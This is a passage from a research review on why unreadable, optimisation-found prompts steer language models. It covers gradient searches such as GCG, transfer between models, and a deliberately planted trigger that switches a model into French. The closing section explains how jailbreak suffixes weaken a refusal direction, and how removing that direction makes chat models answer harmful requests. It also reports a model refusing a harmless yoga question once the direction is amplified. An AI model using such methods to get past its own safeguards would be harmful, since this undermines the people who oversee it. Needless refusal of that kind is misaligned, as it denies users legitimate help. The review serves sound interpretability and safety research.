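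### Switching the differences off

An ablation can test whether the model depends on the features that a probe detects. Melamed and colleagues took the numbers that best distinguished optimised from natural prompts and set them to zero, one layer at a time. For both prompts in each pair, they measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. They expected the ablation to harm the optimised prompts more, because earlier work had found them more fragile.

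In most layers of each model, setting the chosen features to zero harmed both about equally. Doing the same to an equal number of random features did much less damage, so the chosen features mattered to the output. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, an overview of the group's research, concludes that the evidence doesn't support the idea that a dedicated subspace alone explains why optimised prompts work.

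This is the best evidence in either study against the idea that adversarial prompts exploit a special weakness, because the ablation could have disabled the optimised prompts and left the natural ones mostly intact, but it didn't.

The result has exceptions. In some models, ablating the first or last layers had a larger effect, and Melamed and colleagues report that ablating later layers seemed to affect optimised prompts more. Those layers might contain a special mechanism, or the final steps towards the right output might simply be more fragile when the prompt is gibberish.

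The choice of features is also a problem, because features with large values on every input can easily have the largest average differences, and setting them to zero would disrupt any prompt. The randomly chosen features don't control for this, because most of them would have smaller values. A better comparison would use random features with similar values, or replace each feature with its average value instead of zero. The test could also have missed a special mechanism that uses features with smaller values or is spread over several layers.

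### Where the predictions come together

Melamed and colleagues also examined how a natural prompt and its twin come to produce similar outputs. They converted the running representation into next-token probabilities after every layer, as if the network ended there, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for the two prompts.

In instruction-trained models, the predictions began fairly close together, moved apart through the middle layers and came together sharply in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged late.

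The selection of prompts partly guarantees the late convergence that looks like two routes joining, because the researchers kept only pairs whose final outputs had a KL divergence of 10 or less. The predictions for a successful twin must therefore end up near those for the original, whatever happens in the middle of the network.

The early agreement is also hard to interpret, because early layers don't yet have much information about the next token, and two predictions might be similar only because both are uninformative. The divergence in the middle layers is more interesting, but Melamed and colleagues measured it only between natural prompts and their optimised twins. Predictions for two English paraphrases might also diverge and then converge. If they did so to the same extent, the curve would describe how models process any two differently worded prompts.

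### Readable prompts can take different routes too

Small changes to readable prompts can also change which internal connections a model uses. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Ann and Tom arrived, and Tom handed the keys to", which the model should continue with "Ann". For each prompt, they traced which components caused each attention head to attend where it did.

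The prompts fell into clear clusters with different circuits, the components involved and the signals between them. The circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2, but more on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them.

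*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more overlap between prompts. In that study, models used many of the same attention heads whether a prompt described a task or gave examples of it. For a task such as naming a country's capital, these heads also produced the same outputs for both styles of prompt.

Whether two prompts take the same route depends on what researchers compare. The prompts may use the same attention heads while the signals between those heads differ. A different circuit isn't enough to show that gibberish is special, because even English sentences about the same two people can have different circuits. For gibberish to exploit a special weakness, the routes of an autoprompt and its original would have to differ more than those of equally dissimilar English prompts.

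### What evidence of a special route looks like

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. Its developers deliberately taught it this trigger through its training data, so the trigger isn't an autoprompt, but the study's method would work on autoprompts too.

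The method, activation patching, compares three runs. The first contains the trigger. The second replaces the trigger's embeddings with noise, so the model stays in English. The third repeats the second but restores one component's activity from the first. The researchers then calculate

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for French over English in that run. A recovery of 100% means that restoring the component brings back the whole effect.

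Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's tokens into the last position, and no head contributed more than about 3%. The same heads had almost no effect when the tokens were in random order. The signal then passed through the middle of the network, and the feed-forward part of the final layer turned it into a preference for French, with a recovery of about 62%.

In many of the middle layers, a probe for French classified the triggered text as English, although it recognised ordinary French throughout. But disrupting the last position in those layers stopped the switch, so the model was using a signal that the probe couldn't detect. Probes can also mislead by finding information that the model doesn't use.

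Researchers could corrupt an autoprompt and its natural twin until each fails, then use activation patching to restore one component at a time. If different components made the two prompts work again, and English paraphrases didn't show a similar difference, that would be much stronger evidence for a special weakness than unit overlap or a successful probe.

Even the planted trigger shares part of its route with ordinary text. The final layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, and disrupting the last position stops the trigger but also damages the model's other abilities. If a developer found a special route for autoprompts, blocking it might also impair the model's handling of ordinary text wherever the two use the same parts of the network.

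## Do unreadable prompts carry meaning that other models and tasks can use?

Other models can often use unreadable prompts, but in the best-studied cases these prompts still contain many words from the readable text they replaced. This makes it hard to tell how much of the meaning is in the gibberish itself. The idea that gibberish might have useful content comes from an earlier debate about images.

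### The debate about images

In image classification, an adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such changes exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

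average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust when the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature passes only the first test. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

To show that such features exist, they ran a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
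2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard classifier labels the picture a cat, though a person still sees a dog.
3. Add the picture to a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier only on such pictures and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier got 63.3% of normal photographs right when the false labels were random. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, all pictures of a given class got the same false label, so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would give normal photographs those false labels too. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that also helps classify normal photographs.

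Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing useful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the hidden patterns are. They made one set of images that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones. They trained models on each set, both with labels and with methods that need no labels, such as learning to remove noise from a picture. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, models trained with labels on non-robust features reached 64.5% of the accuracy of models trained on ordinary images. Models trained to remove noise reached only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts",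 meaning they help mainly under one way of training.

The same could be true of language, because most of the models in this debate were trained to predict the next token. A string that works on many of them might still depend on a shortcut specific to that training.

### Features that share dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues described what adversarial changes exploit in the data, but not how a network represents it. More recent work points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the network's internal space, and with more directions than dimensions they can't all be at right angles. If every direction v has length 1 and a is how active a feature is, the network's reading of feature j is

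aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference, and it is normally small because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 per feature, but 1 in total, as if feature j itself were strongly present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that the effect also works in the other direction, since training such networks on adversarial examples reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they found that a strong attack made 2.8 times as many features active in the last group of layers as clean images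 did. But they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks that sort inputs into classes through a narrow layer. When they made the layer as wide as the number of classes, the superposition disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They concluded that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't their only possible cause.

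The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training on adversarial examples makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

If superposition also explains adversarial prompts, neither the general nor the special account is quite right, because the interference comes from the same representation that handles ordinary input, but an attack activates features in combinations that ordinary input doesn't produce. Language models are likely to have superposition too. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. But their experiments, like those of Gorton and Lewis, didn't include language models. The results may not carry over to prompts, partly because an attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, whereas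 a prompt search has to swap whole tokens.

### Strings that models can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for garbled strings from which a model can recover a readable text. For a text S, they searched for the string x that maximises

Σ log P(S | x, task)

where the sum covers two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and tasks such as translating x into natural language. An autoprompt search usually targets the model's reply to a prompt. Here the target is the original text itself, so the search favours strings that preserve its content.

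The search starts with the words of S in random order with exclamation marks inserted, then proceeds like other gradient-guided searches. For example, the garbled version of "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." scatters the words and numbers among bits of code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

Duan and colleagues tested the strings on two sets of 100 texts. One contained statements about invented companies and people, so a model couldn't answer questions about them from memory. The other contained easy arithmetic problems. They garbled the texts but asked the questions in plain English. The table shows the average share of correct answers from five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o.

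| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with inserted symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Unnatural string | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The search thus recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by shuffling in the first test and about 45% in the second. Models without instruction training could also read some of the strings. Given eight worked examples in natural language, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the natural ones.

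Results for individual models depend on the layout of the test. In one layout, garbling arithmetic problems lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score only from 0.58 to 0.50. When Duan and colleagues instead put the text in one turn of a conversation and the question in the next, garbling lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.40.

### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, then garbled them and left the answers unchanged. In an automated comparison, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on the natural instructions, winning 49.8% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B.

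For a second comparison they used MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers. They included models trained on random tokens in place of the instructions, and models trained on the answers with no instructions at all:

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
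| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

The instructions made little difference on this test for the two smaller models. Gemma-2-9B scored only about two percentage points lower with no instructions to learn from. The result for Llama-3-70B is more convincing, because unnatural instructions beat both baselines by more than 11 points.

But these baselines only show that the garbled instructions contain some useful information, which could come from original words still in them. The comparison lacks a model trained on the original instructions with their words shuffled. If that model did as well, the tokens added by the search would have contributed nothing.

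The relabelling experiment on images was stricter, because the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. To run a similar experiment on language, researchers could start with one instruction, alter its words until models translate the resulting string into a different instruction, and pair that string with the second instruction's answer. If a model trained on such pairs learned to follow ordinary instructions, the gibberish would have to contain the information it learned from.

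Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled arithmetic problems. These models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, while models trained on natural problems solved 20.6%. The garbled problems therefore share something a model can learn, though it may only be learning which kinds of token to skip.

### Keywords and their order

Duan and colleagues suggest that models read these strings by picking out keywords and inferring how they fit together. To test the first part, they deleted each token in turn and measured how much the final layer's representation changed at the last position. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting tokens that also occur in the natural text generally had more effect than deleting the others. This is good evidence that the model relies mainly on the leftover original words.

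The evidence for reordering is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared the model's representations of the natural and garbled inputs, and found that they grew more similar as the model read more of the question. But later tokens can't change the representations of earlier ones, so the increase must have come from the question tokens, which are the same in both inputs. An easy control would be to compare two unrelated texts followed by the same question, since their representations might also grow more similar.

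They also converted representations from the middle of the network into tokens, to see whether the keywords appeared in a more natural order. In one of the two printed examples, "He sold" appears in the right order. In the other, the keywords of "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives" stay in nearly the same order as in the input, with extra copies of "a" between them.

A model may not need to restore the order. The garbled starfish problem still contains Carly, the starfish, the seastar, the arms and all three numbers. Someone who knew the question was about the total number of arms could probably guess 7 × 5 + 14 = 49.

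### Are the strings features or noise?

Duan and colleagues give the most important evidence about their title claim in their discussion of limitations. They also tried removing the original words from both the starting string and the list of possible replacements, and report that performance was then "significantly sub-optimal", but give no figures. They blame the search algorithm, and a better one might find strings that work without the original words. Until someone finds such strings, the simplest reading is that models can recover the meaning of a text from its own words despite a lot of noise.

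Duan and colleagues compared their unnatural strings with another kind of damaged text, made by keeping only the most influential tokens of each problem. With 70% of the tokens kept and random ones added, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 16% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 50% for the unnatural strings. This comparison is unfair because the deletions can remove numbers that the problem needs. The printed example no longer states that the seastar has 14 arms, so no reader could solve it.

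The search clearly improves on its shuffled starting point, so tolerance of noise isn't the whole explanation. The search may do this by placing related words together, or by adding words that repeat the meaning in another form. For example, the garbled version of a sentence about a share price that rose by 20% has "durch", German for "by" or "through", after the figure.

"Not bugs" is a fair description, because recovering content from damaged text is a useful ability. But Ilyas and colleagues used "features" to mean patterns invisible to people that predict the right answer. Duan and colleagues haven't shown that their strings contain such patterns, because the original words could account for most of the results.

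Strings not built from the original words would give stronger evidence of hidden meaning. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a model's representations of adversarial triggers were closest to those of the target text and of other text with a similar meaning. It suggests that the model in effect processes the triggers as meaningful input instead of gibberish. But the search selected triggers that make the model write such text, so some similarity would be expected whatever the mechanism.

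### Evil twins on other models

If a string works only on the model it was made for, it may depend on accidents of that model's weights. Melamed and colleagues tested 100 evil twins made for Vicuna-7B on that model and others. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 71% of responses from Vicuna-7B, 75% from Gemini Pro, 62% from GPT-4 and 36% from Claude 3 Haiku.

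Gemini Pro did at least as well as the model the strings were made for, probably because the strings retain words from GPT-4's readable guess at the prompt, which was the starting point for all these searches. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which keeps "aerate soil" and "ways" and includes "két", Hungarian for "two". Another twin, of a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI, contains "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI", as well as "Hay", Spanish for "there is", and "vil", Danish for "will".

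These tokens look like gibberish to an English reader but have ordinary meanings in other languages, which a multilingual model would have learned. Not every token has such a meaning, and a few examples can't show how many do. Researchers could delete every recognisable word, in any language, from the twins and test whether the remainder still works on other models.

Melamed and colleagues describe a related case from image generation. The made-up phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2 draw birds, perhaps because parts of the phrase resemble Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

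Leftover words can't explain the results of a second experiment, because its searches started from arbitrary tokens. Melamed and colleagues made twins for Pythia models of different sizes and measured each twin's KL divergence from the original prompt on the other sizes. The twins transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. This is better evidence that unreadable strings can transfer without help from the original wording, but Pythia models are an especially favourable case because they all have the same basic design and were trained on the same data in the same order.

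### Autoprompts on other kinds of model

Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompts that retrieve facts transfer between models with different designs and training. BERT fills in blanks, GPT-2 predicts the next token, and T5 reads the whole input before it writes an answer. The table shows the share of facts that each model retrieved.

| Model tested | Prompts made for BERT-base | Prompts made for GPT-2 medium | Prompts made for T5-large |
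|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.1% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 14.4% | 18.6% | 12.5% |
| T5-large | 32.3% | 28.9% | 42.0% |

Each model did best with its own prompts. Prompts from another type of model scored at best a little above 26.9%, which is the score from always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. Prompts transferred much better between two sizes of the same model. BERT-large, for example, scored 47.0% with the prompts made for BERT-base. This fits the idea that the prompts use shortcuts that depend on how a model learned.

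Some prompts may fail to transfer simply because models split text into tokens differently. A second model may split an invented word such as "slalomgraphers" into a different sequence of tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts sometimes transferred better when one model proposed tokens and another chose among them. Using BERT-base and T5-large together raised the average over 15 models to 29.5%, from 26.9% with BERT-base alone. The prompts found with two models contained more real English words and depended less on word order.

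However, prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium together contained even more real words than those from BERT-base alone but transferred no better, so real words are not enough to make a prompt transfer.

The effect of model size is also unclear. In this study, prompts made for larger models lost more accuracy on other models, whereas larger Pythia models produced the twins that transferred best. Rakotonirina and colleagues had no clear explanation for their result. Size may not be the cause, because the models they compared also differed in design and training data.

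Partial transfer is common too. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) took 100 three-token prompts that each made GPT-2 write a particular two-token output and gave them to GPT-3. Only 4% produced the same two tokens, but 50% produced the same first token. Much of this transfer could come from ordinary word pairs such as "technical skills", which any model trained on English will have learned.

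Transfer is less reliable for strings meant to defeat safety training. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that these strings transferred inconsistently across 13 open models, and even between two sizes of the same chat model.

### What transfer can show

Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so a string that works on several of them probably exploits something they share, which might be training data, a similar architecture or the training task. Some models are also trained on other models' output. Meade and colleagues list Vicuna among the models trained to imitate a larger one.

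Shared data is the best-supported of these causes. Wallace and colleagues' trigger word "nobody" worked because of an association in the dataset, which any model trained on that dataset could learn. Stevinson and colleagues isolated the effect of data in their small networks by keeping the design the same and changing only how strongly the input features were correlated. With uncorrelated features, 5% of attacks transferred between networks, so a shared architecture alone was evidently not enough. The rate rose to 33% when features were correlated in pairs and to 98% when correlations spanned all features, because the correlations forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way.

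But transfer doesn't show that models process unreadable prompts and natural text by the same mechanism. In those small networks, the attacks relied on combinations of features that normal inputs rarely activate, and they still transferred almost perfectly. Language models trained on similar text could all develop the same pathway for gibberish as a side effect. Strings that exploited it would then transfer just as well as strings that models read normally.

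## Are unreadable prompts simply what an unconstrained search finds?

The search alone can explain why autoprompts look strange, but not why models respond to them so confidently. It accepts any string that makes the target probable, and nearly all possible strings are gibberish. If even a tiny share of the gibberish works, the search will mostly find gibberish.

### The missing half of Bayes' rule

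Nando Tezoh and colleagues put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose someone has an answer a and wants to know which question q led to it. Bayes' rule gives

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

The first factor is how probable the question makes the answer. The second, called the prior, is how probable the question is on its own. A standard autoprompt search maximises only the first. This makes the problem ill-posed, because nothing in the objective favours the question a person might have written.

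Some invented numbers show how much the prior matters. Suppose a ten-token question with a perplexity of 20 gives the answer a probability of 0.3, and ten tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of a million give it 0.9. The table shows the negative logarithm of each factor, so lower is better.

| | Answer given prompt | Prompt itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 138.2 | 138.3 |

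A search that uses only the first column selects the gibberish, but including the prior favors the question by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶.

The same arithmetic shows a drawback of the prior. Making the answer 100 times less probable adds only 4.6 to the total, and replacing one rare word in the prompt with a word 100 times as probable cancels that out. The best-scoring prompt can therefore be a fluent question about something else.

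### Sampling questions instead of searching for one

Nando Tezoh and colleagues built an algorithm that draws questions in proportion to P(q | a), using a standard method called Metropolis-Hastings sampling. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer short factual questions, and fine-tuned a second copy on reversed text, so that it writes a question backwards from its answer. For each answer, the algorithm then works as follows:

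1. Draw a starting question from the reversed model.
2. Propose a small edit. With a probability of 60% this replaces one or two tokens, and otherwise it inserts or deletes one. A language model suggests the new tokens from the surrounding words.
3. Compute P(a | q) × P(q) for the old and the new question.
4. Accept the edit with probability min(1, r), where r is the new value divided by the old one, corrected for how readily the algorithm proposes each edit and its reverse.
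5. Repeat many times and keep the final question.

Because step 4 sometimes accepts a worse question, the algorithm can leave a poor solution that a greedy search would be stuck in.

The sampler and GCG were both tested on 371 question-answer pairs. Without the prior, GCG found prompts that made the answer more probable than the true question did, but these prompts had almost no fluency. The sampler's prompts were the most fluent of any method's, and made the answer slightly less probable than the true questions did. When a language model judged which method's prompt was most likely to elicit each answer, it chose the sampler's 329 times. But it was instructed to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so its choices partly measured readability again.

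The sampled questions are often about the wrong thing, as expected from the arithmetic above. Given the answer to a question about when Michigan last beat Ohio State at football, the sampler produced "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?" The sampled question led the model to the target answer in only two of the 13 printed examples. GCG's gibberish did about as badly in these examples, even though it usually made the answer more probable than the true question did. A model this small probably can't answer many of the questions correctly, so the true question is easy to beat on that measure.

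Whether the search produces gibberish depends on its starting point as well as on whether its objective includes the prior. When GCG included the prior but started from random tokens, it still produced gibberish. For the answer "Roger Federer", it found "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". When it started from the reversed model's question, it found "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?", which is close to English. GCG changes one token at a time, and putting one sensible word among nine nonsensical ones probably does little for fluency.

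This also makes it hard to tell how much the sampling contributed. The sampler always began with a fairly fluent question and, by the end, accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits. Scoring the reversed model's first guesses on their own would show how much the edits improved them.

### How many strings are readable?

A rough, illustrative count shows why we would expect a search without the prior to return gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶, strings of ten tokens. If we assume that fluent text offers about 20 reasonable choices for each token, about 20¹⁰, or 10¹³, of those strings are fluent. Unreadable strings therefore outnumber readable ones by about 10³⁴ to one.

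Most of the strings that work will be unreadable unless a readable string is about 10³⁴ times as likely to work as an unreadable one. Even if every readable string worked and only one in 10²⁰ unreadable strings did, the unreadable strings that worked would outnumber the readable ones by about 10¹⁴ to one.

The figure of 20 choices per token is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The human-written prompts that Kervadec and colleagues tested had an average perplexity of about 400. With 400 choices per token, the ratio is still about 10²¹.

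The count would mean little if gibberish never worked, but it sometimes does. In a typical classification prompt, the word "Answer:" separates the text from its label. In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced that word with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, without optimising them. When the task was to sort news stories into four topics, between 21% and 71% of the random strings gave better accuracy than "Answer:", depending on the model. In all four models, random tokens beat "Answer:" more often than did phrases the model had written itself without seeing any examples of the task.

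That is a much easier target than an exact continuation. The prompts also included a worked example, and the model only had to choose among four topics. Even then, "Answer:" was sometimes a poor choice, and GPT-2 XL was right only 46.5% of the time when it was used. Working strings must be far rarer for harder targets. Shuffling a successful autoprompt almost always breaks it, so most strings fail even when they contain exactly the right tokens. But the count is consistent with working strings being both extremely rare and mostly unreadable.

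It doesn't predict exactly what a search will return, because GCG follows gradients instead of drawing strings at random. Some of the strangeness also comes from tokens that only fill a fixed number of slots.

### What fluency costs

An unconstrained search can choose readable strings too, so restricting it to readable strings can't improve the best score available. It is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism when gibberish scores better than English on the search's objective. The size of the difference is more informative, but it is hard to measure because a search restricted to readable prompts may not find the best one.

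Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts, rewarding it when the prompts worked. The prompts were meant to make GPT-2 XL change the sentiment of a review while keeping its content. Without a fluency constraint, prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" had an average perplexity of 254,000 and scored 72.1 for preserving content. With the constraint, which produced prompts such as "I love my life (", the average perplexity fell to 82 and the score to 52.4.

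Readable prompts written by people averaged 64.2 on the same measure, so more than half of the 20-point loss came from the search failing to find good readable prompts, rather than from readability itself.

In their first paper on evil twins, Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term to their search. The version without it came closer to the original prompt's output in 70% of 100 cases. With the term, the search still beat GPT-4's readable guess 81% of the time, compared with 92% without it. But the prompts it produced were still barely fluent. The one for "When were atomic weapons first used?" is a run of fragments ending in "when atomic weapons född used". Because the prompts became only slightly less strange, the experiment doesn't show how well a search limited to readable prompts would do.

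They also removed the roughly 15,000 tokens that didn't appear in a collection of English text, nearly half of Llama's vocabulary. This had no significant effect on how well the prompts matched the originals. The Cyrillic letters and odd symbols in many evil twins are evidently not essential, although the prompts remained garbled without them.

A light fluency constraint can even help. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large, adding random noise at each step to get a range of prompts. The table shows their results without a fluency term and with a small one.

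| Task | Accuracy | Typical perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 87.6% → 88.9% | 940,000 → 19,000 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 75.3% → 86.4% | 1,700,000 → 34,000 |
| Topic of news stories | 74.6% → 76.4% | 3,400,000 → 25,000 |

The unconstrained search may have got stuck before it reached the best prompts. Its prompts may also have overfitted the training examples, a problem that *GFlowPO* (2026) addresses with a similar prior. Shi and colleagues also tried several strengths for the fluency term and chose the best, which slightly favours the constrained version.

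The typical prompts in the right-hand column are still gibberish. But for film reviews, at least, a readable five-token prompt worked about as well as an unreadable one. The fragment 'Kubrick, "The Shining' scored 87.5%, and an unreadable prompt with a perplexity of over a million scored 87.6%.

*ADAPT* (2026) reports a related result for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model. Among the prompts found by GCG, which had no fluency constraint, those that activated the feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Some gibberish may therefore come from a search that hasn't gone far enough. This explanation differs from the counting argument, in which gibberish prompts are genuine solutions that outnumber the readable ones.

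### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

The counting argument also depends on how easily prompts can change a model's output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *What's the Magic Word?* using control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems through their inputs. They kept a short piece of Wikipedia text fixed and asked which next tokens they could make a model choose by placing up to ten tokens before the text. The reachable set is the set of tokens for which such a prompt exists.

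They looked for prompts of one token, then two, and so on, switching to GCG for four tokens or more. The results for Falcon-7B, an open model, were:

| Target token | Reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the Wikipedia text | 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole range, most to least probable | 46% |

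The last row is the most surprising, because a random token from the vocabulary usually makes no sense as the next word, yet the search made it the model's first choice almost half the time. When the search succeeded, improbable tokens needed prompts only barely longer than probable ones did. Some of the least probable tokens needed a prompt of no more than four tokens.

These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern a single token, and controlling a whole sentence is harder. The study didn't test whether readable prompts could produce the same targets. Placing "Repeat the word" and the target in front of the text might work for some targets.

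For a limit in the other direction, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about a single attention layer. The fixed text pushes the layer's output in some direction, and part of that push points away from the target. The added tokens have to cancel this part, and each can contribute only a limited amount. The target is out of reach if

size of the part to cancel > k × γ

where k is the number of added tokens and γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and how large the token representations can be. A longer prompt can therefore overcome a stronger push. The theorem doesn't give a limit for a whole model, which has many such layers with other components between them. *GenCtrl* (2026) takes a different approach, estimating reachable sets from samples of a model's behaviour, with guarantees on the probability of error.

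Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved a much stronger result for attackers who can feed a model any vectors they like instead of real tokens. In most modern transformers, each component computes

output = f(normalised x) + x

where x is the running representation. Normalising x keeps it within a fixed size, so f can shift the result only by a limited amount. The final "+ x" has no such limit. Whatever output someone wants, they can choose an x that lies near it and compensates exactly for the shift. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists. Since this holds for each component, it also holds for the whole stack.

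The proof does not require the model to have learned anything about strange inputs. So for continuous inputs, the existence of a strange input that produces a chosen output is not evidence of a special pathway.

Jiang and Haghtalab warn that their theorems don't directly apply to prompts made of tokens, because a vocabulary contains only a limited set of vectors. The theorems also concern a single pass through the network, whereas a chatbot generates text one token at a time. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports experiments showing that optimised vectors can steer even untrained networks, by changing internal activity in ways that real tokens can't. The continuous prompts that Kervadec and colleagues tested are therefore a poor guide to how gibberish made of real tokens works.

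### Why does any gibberish work?

The search account assumes that some unreadable strings make a model confident in a particular output, but it doesn't explain why they do. If a model responded to every unfamiliar string by spreading its probability widely over the vocabulary, the search would find no unreadable strings that worked, even though just as many would exist.

Training doesn't obviously produce such a model or rule one out. It rewards good predictions on text that people write, so it does little to directly shape what the model does with strings that almost never occur. The model's behaviour on those strings has to come from what it learned for ordinary text, or from side effects of that learning.

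Unreadable strings could work because the model picks out familiar pieces of them, as the general account holds, or because it processes them by a separate route, as the special account holds. In either case, a search with no preference for readable text would return mostly gibberish, as long as enough unreadable strings worked.

The unreadability of autoprompts is therefore not evidence for one account over the other. Kervadec and colleagues had better evidence for the special account, because they found that human-written prompts and prompts found by a search activated different units inside the network. But these prompts differed both in readability and in how they were made. Sampling could help separate the two differences. Researchers could collect readable and unreadable prompts that an algorithm had found for the same answer, keep only pairs that made the answer about equally probable,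 and test whether the unreadable ones still activated different units.

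## Do prompts that defeat safety training exploit ordinary processing?

Prompts that defeat safety training largely do exploit ordinary processing. The machine-made suffixes that researchers have studied most closely use ordinary attention to weaken the same internal refusal signal that plain harmful requests produce. But these suffixes take up a larger share of the model's attention than readable ones do, and weakening the strongest attention links stops most of them with little harm to the model's other abilities.

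The ablation studies of autoprompts couldn't have shown how prompts overcome refusal, because the autoprompts reproduced harmless Wikipedia continuations that a model wouldn't refuse to write. Only one of the six models that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested had instruction training. The probes that distinguished autoprompts from natural prompts couldn't have shown it either, because those autoprompts were also harmless.

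### The signal behind a refusal

In a chat model, the chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the start of the model's answer. By the time the model has processed these tokens, its internal representation already contains a signal that largely determines whether it will refuse.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple form of this signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they calculated

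refusal direction = average representation of harmful requests − average representation of harmless requests

Removing this direction from the representation at every layer made models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests answer many of them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

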